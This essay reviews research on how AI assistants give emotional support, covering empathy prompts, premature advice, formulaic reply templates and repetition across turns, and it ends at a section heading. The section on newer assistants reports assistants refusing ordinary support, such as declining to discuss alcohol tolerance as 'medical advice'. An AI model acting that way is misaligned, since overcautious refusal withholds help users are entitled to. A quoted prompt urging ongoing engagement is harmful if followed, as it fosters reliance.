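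Conversations with a poor turn were longer, averaging 11.7 turns against 9.5, and the statistical model did not adjust for length. If every reply had a 3% chance of being marked poor, a five-turn conversation would have a 14% chance of containing at least one poor mark, and a 20-turn conversation a 46% chance. Poor replies could also make conversations longer, because people whose assistants misunderstand them have to keep explaining. The backpacker went through four rounds of feedback before getting a usable plan. Users also wrote longer messages in conversations with a poor turn, averaging 190 characters against 141, perhaps because their problems were harder. A hard problem could lead to both a poor reply and a disappointing conversation without the reply causing the disappointment.

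Participants rated the replies after the conversation had ended, just before they rated the conversation as a whole, so someone who finished in a bad mood might have marked down earlier replies that had seemed acceptable at the time.

The same doubts apply to the finding that participants aged 26 to 55 were 0.86 to 0.97 points less willing to use the assistant again after a conversation with a poor turn. To measure the effect of one bad reply, researchers would have to insert it at random into some conversations and not others.

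### Who wanted empathy

Participants rated how much empathy they wanted from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). People with a personal problem wanted 0.68 points more than people with an information task, and people with a work problem wanted 0.41 points more. They also began these conversations in a worse mood and considered them more important. Several older age groups wanted more empathy than the youngest participants, but only eight people were aged 18 to 25, so that comparison is weak.

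Suh and colleagues also report that people who are good at reappraisal, the habit of reframing a situation to change how they feel about it, wanted less empathy for personal and work problems. Their discussion suggests these people may prefer concise, solution-focused replies. If so, a designer could have the assistant give them advice straight away.

The coefficients don't support this. For information tasks, the baseline, each extra point on the seven-point reappraisal scale went with 0.107 points more desired empathy. The slope was 0.151 lower for personal problems and 0.160 lower for work problems, which makes it −0.044 and −0.053. For either kind of problem, someone who scored two points higher on reappraisal would be expected to want about a tenth of a point less empathy, on a scale from 1 to 3.

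The paper gives no margin of error for these combined slopes, which are close to zero. The two adjustments are statistically significant, which is evidence that reappraisal matters differently for information tasks than for problems. Overall, though, skilled reappraisers wanted slightly more empathy than everyone else with information tasks and about the same amount with their problems.

Neither the topic nor the amount of empathy people wanted predicted how much they felt they received. An assistant could therefore do badly even with someone who wanted very little empathy.

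### What a system prompt changed

The comparison between assistants is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. The two versions of GPT-4 differed only in the system prompt, and the one without the empathy prompt scored 0.35 points lower overall. GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 points lower than the prompted version, and Llama 2 scored 0.47 points lower. The scores of the three assistants without the prompt did not differ reliably.

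The prompt gave GPT-4 a long list of questions to consider before replying. Several closely match the complaints, including "Have I asked for permission before providing advice or solutions?" and one about whether to offer advice at all or simply listen and validate. Another is about asking enough clarifying questions before turning a user away, which is what P76 would have wanted. Because the prompt combined all these instructions, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

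The prompt's benefit may be larger than the estimated 0.35. The statistical model compares assistants while holding constant whether a conversation had a poor turn, so if the prompt prevented some poor turns, the estimate leaves out that part of its benefit. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the prompt and the rating form from the same seven dimensions, so they had in effect told the assistant what users would be marking. Users might have noticed a smaller improvement if they hadn't seen the definitions before every conversation.

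Participants still marked some turns as poor, and Suh and colleagues conclude that prompting may not fully meet each user's particular needs. They don't report how many of those turns came from the prompted assistant. The prompt also told GPT-4 to encourage ongoing engagement and maintain an evolving relationship with the user. That could raise ratings while making people more reliant on the assistant, a risk the researchers acknowledge but didn't measure.

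### Refusals in newer assistants

Suh and colleagues published the study in a journal in February 2026, but its models date from 2023. The researchers also ran them with very little randomness, which may have made their replies more alike. The participants all worked for one technology company, where many were software engineers and attitudes to AI leaned positive. Their standards for a good reply may differ from those of people who rarely use such tools.

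Newer OpenAI documents are relevant to P76's complaint. The *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, includes a sample reply to a user who asks about painless ways to commit suicide. The assistant says it is sorry the user feels this way, refuses to describe methods, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. For a user who says they want to shoot someone, the guidelines recommend offering help rather than only refusing. P76's message involved no such danger, so under these rules P76 should have received at least as much support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also commits the company to giving people a supportive space while guiding them towards friends, family or professionals when appropriate.

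These documents describe what OpenAI intends, but users were still reporting painful refusals in 2025. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal when seeking support. One told the assistant that alcohol affected him more as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He already knew he could see a doctor, and he felt infantilised.

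Tang and colleagues also showed both groups examples of refusals from news stories and Reddit, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how helpful or harmful each would be. Users' ratings averaged 3.64, just on the harmful side of the midpoint, and professionals' averaged 4.07. The difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and most of the examples described bad experiences. In the interviews, the professionals generally supported referring people to human care, but some wanted the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings first. One user had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

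Softer wording did not satisfy everyone. One woman said gentle refusals contained "boilerplate language you start to recognize", even in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She preferred a blunt refusal, although it had made her feel ashamed, because she could at least tell what was happening.

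## How assistants' advice-giving compares with that of trained helpers

P3 reported that the assistant jumped to solutions too soon, but one user's report can't show whether a trained helper would have waited, or how often assistants give advice too early. To find out, researchers need transcripts from assistants and trained helpers, with each reply labeled by what it does.

### Four older models as therapists

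*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called BOLT for this comparison. The human data are 259 recorded sessions, mostly of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as heavy drinking. Earlier researchers had rated 155 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low.

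Chiu and colleagues did not want to expose distressed people to untested models, so they simulated the clients. They gave GPT-4 the transcript of a real session and told it to play the same client talking to a different therapist. The model under test played the therapist for up to 20 turns. Its prompt began "Act as if you're a professional therapist" and imitated prompts Reddit users had shared. In a second set-up, the model wrote only the next reply to a real client in a real session. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all long since superseded.

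A prompted GPT model then labelled each therapist turn with whichever of 13 behaviours it contained. Six are reflections, in which the therapist restates the client's needs, emotions, values, inner conflicts or strengths, or the consequences of the client's actions. Three are open questions about experiences, perspectives or emotions. The other four are problem-solving, planning, psychoeducation (explaining symptoms or techniques) and normalising, which includes validation and reassurance.

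In the human sessions, good therapists offered problem-solving 9.2 percentage points less often than poor ones. They also reflected emotions 8.3 points more often and began doing so 5.3 turns earlier. The models offered problem-solving more often than the average human therapist, by 31.9 points for GPT-4, 23.1 for GPT-3.5, 19.9 for the larger Llama 2 and 8.5 for the smaller one. All four also offered it more often than the poor therapists did. When a client had just shared a negative emotion, the gap between GPT-4 and the average therapist narrowed to 18.1 points.

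All four models also reflected emotions somewhat more than the average therapist, and they reflected needs and strengths more than even the good therapists did. GPT-4 normalised 24.9 points more often than the average therapist. Chiu and colleagues treat this as a weakness because the poor therapists in their sample normalised more than the good ones, but normalising includes the validation that many complaining users want. However, GPT-4 asked about clients' experiences 14.2 points less often than the average therapist and about their emotions 9.5 points less often.

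Models may give more advice partly because their replies are longer. A therapist's whole turn might be "And then what happened?", while a model that writes a paragraph has room to reflect, reassure and advise. Since one turn can receive several labels, longer replies would raise the count for nearly every label.

BOLT also gives stronger evidence that the models gave too much advice than that they gave it too early. GPT-4 began problem-solving only half a turn sooner than the average therapist, and the larger Llama 2 model began 0.9 turns sooner. Anyone who advises more often will tend to give their first advice sooner, even if they don't habitually open with it.

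The classifier made many mistakes. Its macro-F1 score was 57.7%, against 14.1% for random labels. An F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of true cases the classifier found. Macro-F1 averages this over all 13 behaviours, so it doesn't show how well the classifier recognised problem-solving in particular. But the models' replies also contained more words about goals and plans, and the results were similar on a second set of 212 more varied therapy transcripts. A gap of 31.9 points is unlikely to be all classifier error, though the exact figure is unreliable.

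### Eight chatbots and messages about depression

BOLT asked models to act as therapists, which few people do when they mention a bad week to an assistant. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025) looked at what commercial chatbots say without that instruction. One part of the research studied 13,700 messages, and a separate part studied the responses of eight chatbots.

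All 13,700 messages come from conversations with one chatbot, SimSimi, between 2016 and 2021. Half are from users and half are SimSimi's replies, which it picks from answers other users have taught it. Of the 3,108 replies that annotators judged relevant to depression, 29.0% were empathetic, 26.9% showed active listening, 21.8% asked an open question and only 7.1% offered a solution. The annotators set aside another 3,042 replies as irrelevant. If those are included, the empathetic share falls to about 15%.

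Of 4,073 messages about low mood that users sent to a companion chatbot, 75.3% expressed depressed feelings, as in "I'm sad. I need your hug." Only 4.1% asked for ways of dealing with depression. People may bring different needs to ChatGPT, but a chatbot that answered all these messages with advice would usually be giving advice the user hadn't asked for.

In the other part of the study, the researchers sent 15 such sentences, three times each, to Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri, ChatGPT, Replika, Woebot and Wysa. Of the 234 relevant replies, 50.4% offered solutions and 13.7% were empathetic. ChatGPT offered solutions in 40 of its 42 replies, or 95.2%. Wysa did so in 47.2% of its replies, while Woebot almost always asked the user to confirm what they meant.

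ChatGPT's 95.2% is the share of its replies that annotators labelled as solutions, not the share that put the solution first. Each reply got one label, so a reply that apologised and then advised counted as a solution. ChatGPT often began "I'm sorry that you're feeling sad" and then suggested yoga, deep breathing, exercise or meditation in more than 250 words. Whether such a reply is solution-first depends on whether a stock apology counts as an acknowledgement. Three of the 15 sentences also asked about dealing with depression, such as "What is the best cure for depression?", so a solution was a fair answer to those. For the voice assistants, a "solution" was usually a page of search results.

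This part of the study is small, and it used a version of ChatGPT that still introduced itself "As an AI language model". But it shows ChatGPT answering a one-line message with a long list of tips, a behaviour that BOLT's therapist prompt may have hidden.

### Newer models ask more questions

The most direct recent comparison with clinicians suggests the opposite. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra against human therapists in 19 transcripts, mostly of cognitive behavioural therapy. The models wrote the next reply at each point in the human sessions and also led 40 sessions with simulated patients. A language model labelled every turn, and its labels agreed with those of five licensed psychologists about as well as the psychologists' labels agreed with one another. The table gives the share of turns containing each move,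 averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information or detail | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting, validating or summarising | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Planning a concrete next step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Explaining a mechanism or method | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

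The models planned next steps about as often as the therapists did, and in their own sessions they almost never taught a skill. However, they asked too many questions. Baldo and colleagues found many cases in which the model kept probing after the patient had said enough to move on, when a therapist would have turned to something practical.

The prompts were too different to conclude that models stopped over-advising between 2023 and 2026. Baldo and colleagues limited each reply to two sentences and let it do only one thing, which was to ask something, reflect or suggest what to focus on. Advice wasn't an option, and a model that asked a question couldn't also acknowledge anything. The low rate of reflection in the human sessions may therefore be largely due to the prompt. The therapists were also speaking face to face, so they could acknowledge someone by nodding.

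Models behaved differently again when Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) gave them a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* tested ten models available in May 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 96 specially written conversations, human coders found no replies of the kinds this therapy forbids, such as confrontation. The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions with patients who used alcohol or other drugs. They made at least 2.8 reflections for every question, compared with 1.2 for the addiction psychiatrist. Their median replies were 27 to 46 words long, compared with seven for the psychiatrist.

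GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries can avoid pushing advice when told how, so the complaint is mostly about what assistants do by default. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested four models as advisers to seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another language model, GPT-5.4, counted premature problem-solving about 0.7 times per conversation for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, once for GPT-4.1 and 4.3 times for Mistral-Medium. It found no case of any model rushing past an emotional disclosure.

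These models acknowledged the feeling but sometimes gave advice before learning enough about the situation, much as GPT-4 had done in BOLT. Fonseca and colleagues describe this fault as common to all four, but Mistral-Medium did this at least four times as often as any of the others. All four also wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as their users, averaging about 280 to 590 words per reply. The researchers argue that such long replies don't suit someone in acute distress, because stress reduces how much a person can take in. The study has no human helpers for comparison, and no person checked GPT-5.4's counts.

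*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that, with cooperative simulated clients, both general models and models trained for counselling often affirmed, reassured and reflected emotion. Clients who resisted became much less cooperative and more argumentative when talking to the counselling models. The paper suggests that these models may have learned to meet resistance with confrontation. Tests with cooperative clients could therefore miss how an assistant responds when a user says its advice isn't helping. When P3 said this, the assistant offered the same solution again.

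### Whether the order matters

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that, in single replies, AI assistants usually paraphrase and validate before they advise. Research on human conversations suggests that this sequence is missing a step.

The communication researcher Bo Feng proposed in 2009 that a helper should first give emotional support, then ask about the problem and analyse it, and only then advise. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested this with 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read a conversation in which a friend advised them about a failed exam or an underpaid job, and imagined it was real. Six of the eleven versions of each conversation contained all three moves, with one version for each possible order. Four others paired advice with one of the other moves, and one contained advice alone.

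Students in both countries rated the advice higher, and said they were more likely to follow it, when it came after both support and inquiry. Adding either move raised the Americans' ratings of the advice more than the Chinese students'. Feng had predicted this, reasoning that people in more individualist cultures expect more attention to their feelings and competence and are quicker to take advice as a slight.

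Inquiry also has a practical purpose. Feng points out that even people who ask for advice may get something that doesn't suit their situation or that they have already tried. An assistant that says "That sounds so stressful" and then gives seven tips has offered support without first asking about the person's situation. P60 had a similar experience, getting a shorter list after complaining of being overwhelmed.

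People reading a scripted conversation may not react as they would in a real one. MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes*, had 228 people discuss a current problem with a friend and coded the transcripts. Advice was better received when it came with better emotional support, partly because it seemed more polite. But the researchers didn't control what the friends said, and friends who comfort well may also give better advice.

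The content of advice matters as well as its timing. In Feng's dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, American and Chinese students responded better to advice when the giver explained why it would work, whether it was feasible and what its limits were. Assistants that list yoga, breathing and exercise usually explain none of this, wherever the list comes in the reply.

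### Matching the support to the need

A fixed sequence can also be wrong for the person. Someone whose father has died can't undo the death, but someone disputing a gas bill can act, and may be upset mainly because they don't know what to do. Psychologists who study matching argue that support should fit the problem and the person's state at the time. Early on, people often want to stand by their own view of what happened and aren't ready to consider another.

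The response people want when they are upset may not be the one that helps them recover. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, showed participants a distressing film and varied how a listener responded when they talked about it. The researchers expected empathic responses to ease distress only temporarily, and responses that helped people see the film differently to bring recovery. Empathic responses helped participants feel supported, but reframing did more for their recovery.

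This makes complaints harder to use as a guide. A user who gets ten warm, validating replies might rate them all highly and feel no better the next day. But the experiment doesn't show that lists of tips help, because reframing changes how a person understands an event, while most advice tells them what to do about it. Distress over a film is also milder and simpler than distress over a bereavement or a bad marriage, and viewers have no practical problem to solve.

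Sometimes the right reply is prompt advice. A person who writes "I'm panicking, my passport's gone and my flight leaves in three hours, what do I do?" has named the feeling and asked a question. A paragraph about how frightening this must be would waste their time. Some of the users Cao and colleagues interviewed counted clear directions as a form of empathy, and there is similar evidence from advice between people. Guntzviller, Pulido and colleagues (2020), in *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages*, found that both advisers and the people they advised rated the help more highly when the adviser had been more intent on solving the problem. How much the adviser wanted to give emotional support made no such difference. The study measured what advisers meant to do rather than the order in which they did it, so it doesn't contradict Feng's results, but it does count against treating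 problem-solving as a failure of care.

An assistant can also give advice and ask a question in the same reply, an option that Feng's three steps leave out. It can tell the traveller to call the airline and the consulate, and ask which country they are in. If the first suggestion is useless, the traveller can say so in a few words. Wrong advice does more harm when someone has just described something painful and hasn't asked for advice, because they then have to explain themselves again to a listener who seems to have missed the point.

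### Why models advise so readily

Chiu and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people compare a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. They argue that this rewards the model for completing tasks and for replies that seem immediately helpful, whereas therapy aims at changes over weeks. The people comparing the replies usually have no training in therapy.

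The explanation is plausible, and one finding suggests it could hold even with expert judges. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to mental health questions above those written by other therapists. Gemini's answers were also longer. If professionals reading single answers prefer full ones, ordinary raters may well do the same, and a model trained on their choices would learn to answer fully straight away. Such comparisons put a good question at a disadvantage because its benefit comes a turn later.

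But BOLT doesn't test this. All four of its models had been through this kind of training, so it had no untrained model to compare them with. Even among these four, the excess of problem-solving ranged from 8.5 to 31.9 points. Chiu and colleagues also cite the training to explain why the models normalised and explained so much, while Baldo and colleagues tentatively cite it to explain the opposite fault, asking too many questions. If the training can explain both too few questions and too many, it predicts very little until someone specifies what the raters rewarded.

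The preferences used to train a model do seem to matter. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports that small models trained on preferences about counselling can become more attuned to the client while persisting less with the client's own goal. Training on preferences can therefore push a model away from problem-solving as well as towards it. However, the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, and human coders agreed only modestly about persistence. *Are You Listening to Me?* (Knob, Rigatti and colleagues, 2025) summarises another study, in which researchers used human feedback to adapt a model for psychology and found no significant difference from the original.

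Besides preference training, assistants' habit of giving too much advice may come from the human writing that language models first learn from. That writing includes many advice columns and forum answers whose writers had one chance to reply and couldn't ask anything. The poor therapists in BOLT's recordings over-advised too, so the habit isn't unique to machines. The prompt can also have a large effect. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to focus less on offering solutions, the share of its replies with problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, so it could evidently offer fewer solutions than it did by default. The same instruction barely changed GPT-3.5, whose share went from 40.1% to 39.2%.

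Researchers could isolate the effect of preference training by sending the same emotional messages to one model before and after that stage, without asking it to act as a therapist, and counting how often it gives advice before acknowledging the user's feelings or asking questions. The earlier version would already need to be able to hold a conversation, because a model fresh from its initial training may just continue the user's message. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one using outsiders' ratings of single replies and the other using the users' own ratings of whole conversations. If Chiu and colleagues are right, the first copy should give more advice.

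## How repetitive assistants' supportive replies are

Language models repeat themselves in many kinds of writing, and Zhan and colleagues cite three studies that found this. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that answers to the same request resemble one another, whether they come from one model or several. Shaib and colleagues (2024) found that models reuse sentence patterns. Namuduri and colleagues (2025) found that models organise texts in similar ways even when the content differs.

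Those studies were not about emotional support. A user who writes about a missed promotion and later about a dying parent might get two replies that share no phrases but both restate the problem, call the feeling understandable and offer tips.

### Writing a reply as a string of letters

Gueorguieva and colleagues based their ten tactics on psychological research on empathy and support, and three raters revised the list while coding real replies. The list excludes tactics that were too rare to count, such as prayers, thanks and pet names. In the first study, less than 3% of the text fell outside the ten tactics.

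| Tactic | Letter in the pattern | Sample phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry" |
| Empowerment | E | "You've got this" |
| Validation | V | "That makes sense" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You said you just left your job" |
| Reappraisal | R | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
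| Self-disclosure | none | "That happened to me too" |
| Assistance | none | "I'm here for you" |
| Questioning | none | "What happened?" |

The raters labelled phrases rather than whole sentences. In "it's understandable that you feel hurt", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. They counted several pieces of advice in a row as one, because it is hard to tell where each begins. When all three raters coded the same 100 replies, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

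A reply then becomes a string of letters, which the researchers can search with regular expressions, a notation for finding patterns in text. Most of the AI replies begin with the pattern `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, a question mark means the preceding item is optional, and a plus sign means the preceding item appears one or more times.

Suppose an assistant writes this to the woman whose manager laughed at her draft: "I'm so sorry. Your manager mocked your work in front of everyone, and it makes sense that you wanted to disappear. You're stronger than you feel. You could ask for a private meeting, since criticism is easier to discuss one to one."

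The reply's string is XPVPEAI. "I'm so sorry" is the optional X. The next sentence restates the event, validates her reaction and restates the reaction, giving PVP, which matches `[PV]+`. "You're stronger than you feel" is empowerment (E) and matches the optional `[XE]?`. The suggestion of a meeting is advice (A) and the reason for it is information (I), which together match `[AIP]+`.

If the reply had started with "Ask for a private meeting", its first letter would have been A, so it wouldn't have matched. A reply that opened with a question or a story about the helper's own awful boss wouldn't match either.

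### How many replies fit

In Study 1, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered the same 101 Reddit posts, on subjects from romantic relationships to travel. For comparison, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. In Study 2, newer models from the same three families wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 other posts. Its human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words under the same posts. People labelled the replies in Study 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled those in Study 2.

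The researchers also tested a longer template, which adds two more rounds after the opening pattern. In each round, some mix of validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal leads back to advice, information or paraphrasing. The table's last column shows the average share of a matching reply's tactics that the longer template covers.

| Writer | Matches the opening pattern | Matches the longer template | Share of a matching reply covered |
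|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people with psychology degrees | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

In Study 1, each AI reply used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics on average, about as many as the human replies (5.5), but the models chose nearly the same tactics every time. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 97% of each model's replies, validation in at least 90% and advice in at least 89%. None of the 303 AI replies contained self-disclosure. In Study 2, GPT-4o's replies were also similar in length, averaging 179 words with a standard deviation of 8. The standard deviation for the Reddit comments was 99 words, although only the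 models had a word limit.

The models also repeat the same few moves within a reply. *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems*, the slides for Zhan's doctoral defence (2026), reports that 62% of AI replies and 34% of human ones contained the sequence "paraphrase, validate, paraphrase". The difference was smaller for "advice, information, advice", at 30% against 21%. The labelling rules make the first sequence easy to produce, since "it's understandable that you feel hurt" already counts as two of its three steps. But the same rules applied to the human replies, which contained the sequence about half as often.

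The opening pattern is easier to match than "acknowledge, then advise" would be, because its final part accepts a paraphrase on its own. For example, "it's understandable that you feel hurt" matches as the string VP, though it contains no advice. At least 13.7% of Llama 3.3's replies matched without any advice or information, since 87.9% matched and at most 74.2% contained either (54.6% contained advice and 19.6% contained information).

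The comparison with people has two weaknesses, both of which would make the human replies look more like the models'. The human writers in Study 1 read instructions suggesting that they "identify what the narrator is feeling first", which is roughly how the template begins. Gueorguieva and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a few of the writers had used AI.

The researchers built the template to fit replies in which the models' habits were already visible, and a template built around human replies might fit people better. Each model is also a single writer, while the human figures pool 27 people in Study 1 and commenters on 1,000 posts in Study 2. One friend who always says "oh no, what happened?" may be as predictable as GPT-4o. A fairer test would compare each person's replies with that person's other replies. But pooling can't explain why models from three developers share a template.

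The 11.7% for Reddit commenters needs particular care. Self-disclosure appeared in 68.2% of their comments, and a comment that opens with the writer's own divorce can't match. An assistant could produce that kind of variety only by making up personal experiences. Errors by the automatic labeller may also have broken up strings that would otherwise have matched. Its F1 score against the human labels from Study 1 averaged 0.70, and was only 0.59 for the validation label.

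### Acknowledgement before advice

These results seem to contradict the complaint that assistants open with solutions. A reply that opens with advice can't match the pattern, so at most about 12% of any model's replies in Study 1 could have opened that way. The limit is higher in Study 2, where up to 38% of Qwen3's replies didn't match, but many of those may have opened with something other than advice.

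Much of the contradiction may come from the prompt, which told the models in Study 1 to act as a peer supporter and "write an appropriate and empathic response". The template describes how these models respond when asked for empathy. The paper calls it a baseline that a user's stored preferences or a custom persona might change.

A reply can also fit the template and still draw the complaint. In Chin and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote "I'm sorry that you're feeling sad" before a long list of tips. Under Gueorguieva and colleagues' rules, that reply starts with XPA, which matches the template.

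Gueorguieva and colleagues quote a similar reply from GPT-4 Turbo to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply begins with about 60 words of sympathy and restating the problem, followed by six numbered strategies, including time limits, jumping jacks and positive self-talk. GPT-4 Turbo didn't ask what happened or whether the person was safe now. The three models in Study 1 rarely asked questions, doing so in 1% to 11% of their replies.

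Paraphrasing is also a weak form of acknowledgement. "Your manager read your draft aloud. Ask her for a meeting" has the string PA and matches the template, though it doesn't mention how the woman felt. Most of the AI replies contained validation somewhere, so replies like this were probably uncommon. But a coder can't rely on the template to count solution-first replies.

Advice was less common in Study 2, appearing in 55% of replies from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% of Qwen3's. Newer models may give advice less often, but the posts and the labeller also changed between the two studies, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

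### Repetition from one turn to the next

Zhan and colleagues measured tactic stickiness, or how often a tactic carries over into the next turn, to see whether assistants change their approach as a conversation develops. For example, if an assistant paraphrases, validates, advises and informs in its first turn, then paraphrases, validates and advises in its second, three of the four tactics carry over. If it validates, advises and asks a question in its third turn, two of the second turn's three tactics carry over.

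Three of the four tactics in the first turn reappear, as do two of the three in the second. That is five repeats out of a possible seven, which gives a stickiness of 0.71. The new question in the third turn doesn't lower the score because stickiness measures only whether earlier tactics are repeated.

The AI conversations came from SENSE-7 and from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Three language models picked out the ones in which users wanted emotional support, which left 322 conversations with 1,719 replies. These were compared with 50 conversations containing 315 replies by human supporters. Stickiness was 0.27 for the humans, against 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Llama 2, which all date from 2023 or earlier.

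Zhan and colleagues also used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It uses a language model to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other, then averages how close the matches are. Consecutive human replies scored 0.87 and consecutive AI replies 0.86, so by this measure the models were no more repetitive than the humans.

BERTScore compares what sentences are about, so it can miss a repeated move when the subject changes. "It makes sense that you're worried about rent" and "It makes sense that you miss your sister" do the same thing for the listener but are about different subjects. BERTScore can also rate two different moves as similar if both are about the user's job. Simple counts of shared word pairs did show a difference, with at least four times as much overlap between consecutive AI replies as between human ones, so some of the repetition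 was in the wording as well as the moves.

Stickiness is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't capture whether replies suit the conversation. Zhan and colleagues give examples on the project's web page. In one, an assistant paraphrases and validates in each of three turns, for a stickiness of 1. A human supporter also scores 1, by asking someone who missed a promotion why they felt discouraged, whether it was nepotism, and what race the successful candidate was. Those questions follow the conversation, even if the last is blunt. Another supporter scores 0 by moving from a question to "I know what you need" and then to urging prayer. The person had just said they wished someone could understand how overwhelmed they felt.

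The automatic labels are also inconsistent. On the same page, a supporter's "Do you wanna talk about what happened?" is labelled as a question, but a model's "Would you like to talk more about what's been on your mind?" gets no label. Zhan and colleagues report that the assistants asked questions in 25 to 34% of turns and the humans in 42%. The real difference may be smaller if the labeller often misses polite offers like the model's.

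### How much of the gap comes from longer replies

The human supporters wrote short messages, averaging 21 words and about two different tactics, and that alone would keep their stickiness low. If a helper picked two of the ten tactics at random each turn, any tactic from the last turn would have a 2 in 10 chance of appearing again, so stickiness would be about 0.2. If the helper picked five at random, stickiness would rise to about 0.5, even though the helper would be no more inclined to repeat tactics out of habit.

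Zhan and colleagues list the number of tactics per turn for two small Qwen3 models, but not for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They tested the Qwen3 models before and after various kinds of training, including a method called MINT that rewards a change of tactics. The table compares the measured stickiness with the level expected from random choice, which is the number of tactics per turn divided by ten.

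| Supporter | Different tactics per turn | Stickiness from random choice | Measured stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Smaller Qwen3, unmodified | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Larger Qwen3, unmodified | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Smaller Qwen3, trained for counselling quality | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smaller Qwen3, trained for quality and more tactics per turn | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

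By this estimate, the number of tactics accounts for the whole gap between the humans and the smaller unmodified model, and for nearly nine-tenths of the gap for the larger one. The last two rows also support this, since stickiness rises almost exactly in step with the number of tactics. The Qwen3 models wrote each reply as the next turn in a human supporter's conversation and never saw their own earlier replies, so their stickiness scores of 0.51 and 0.57 can't be the result of copying those replies.

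GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were given their earlier replies, so they may have repeated themselves for additional reasons. Alongside stickiness, Zhan and colleagues plot how often a tactic appears when it was absent from the previous turn. Longer replies raise both rates, so a wide difference between them is better evidence of repetition than a high stickiness score. The difference was small for the human supporters, but the researchers call it "dramatic" for the models. They show the rates as bars without numbers, so the exact difference is not available.

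A wide difference could still come from a fixed preference for some tactics. A model might advise in 90% of its turns and disclose something about itself in 10%, regardless of what it did in the previous turn. Averaged over those two tactics, the chance of seeing a tactic again would be 82% if it was in the last turn and 18% if it wasn't. If Zhan and colleagues averaged their rates over the ten tactics this way, such a preference could explain much of what they found. This would fit their other figures, which show advice in 64 to 89% of the assistants' turns and information in 63 to 80%.

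Zhan and colleagues' measurements do show assistants repeating tactics at "nearly double the human rate", but this is mostly because the assistants' replies are longer and contain more tactics, at least for the models for which this can be calculated. The rest of the gap probably reflects a strong preference for a few tactics more than a tendency to repeat whichever one was just used. The cause may not matter to users, since advice in nearly every turn is tiresome either way. It does matter to developers, because an assistant that used two tactics per turn instead of five would repeat itself less without any training in variety.

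The human supporters are also a modest standard for comparison. A language model rated their replies 2.9 out of 5 for overall empathy, compared with 3.6 and 3.75 for the two unmodified Qwen3 models. It marked the supporters down for dismissing emotions and rarely validating them. Several of the conversations open with the same message, which suggests the problems were set in advance. Experienced counsellors talking to real clients might repeat themselves either more or less often than these supporters did.

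### Whether repetition puts users off

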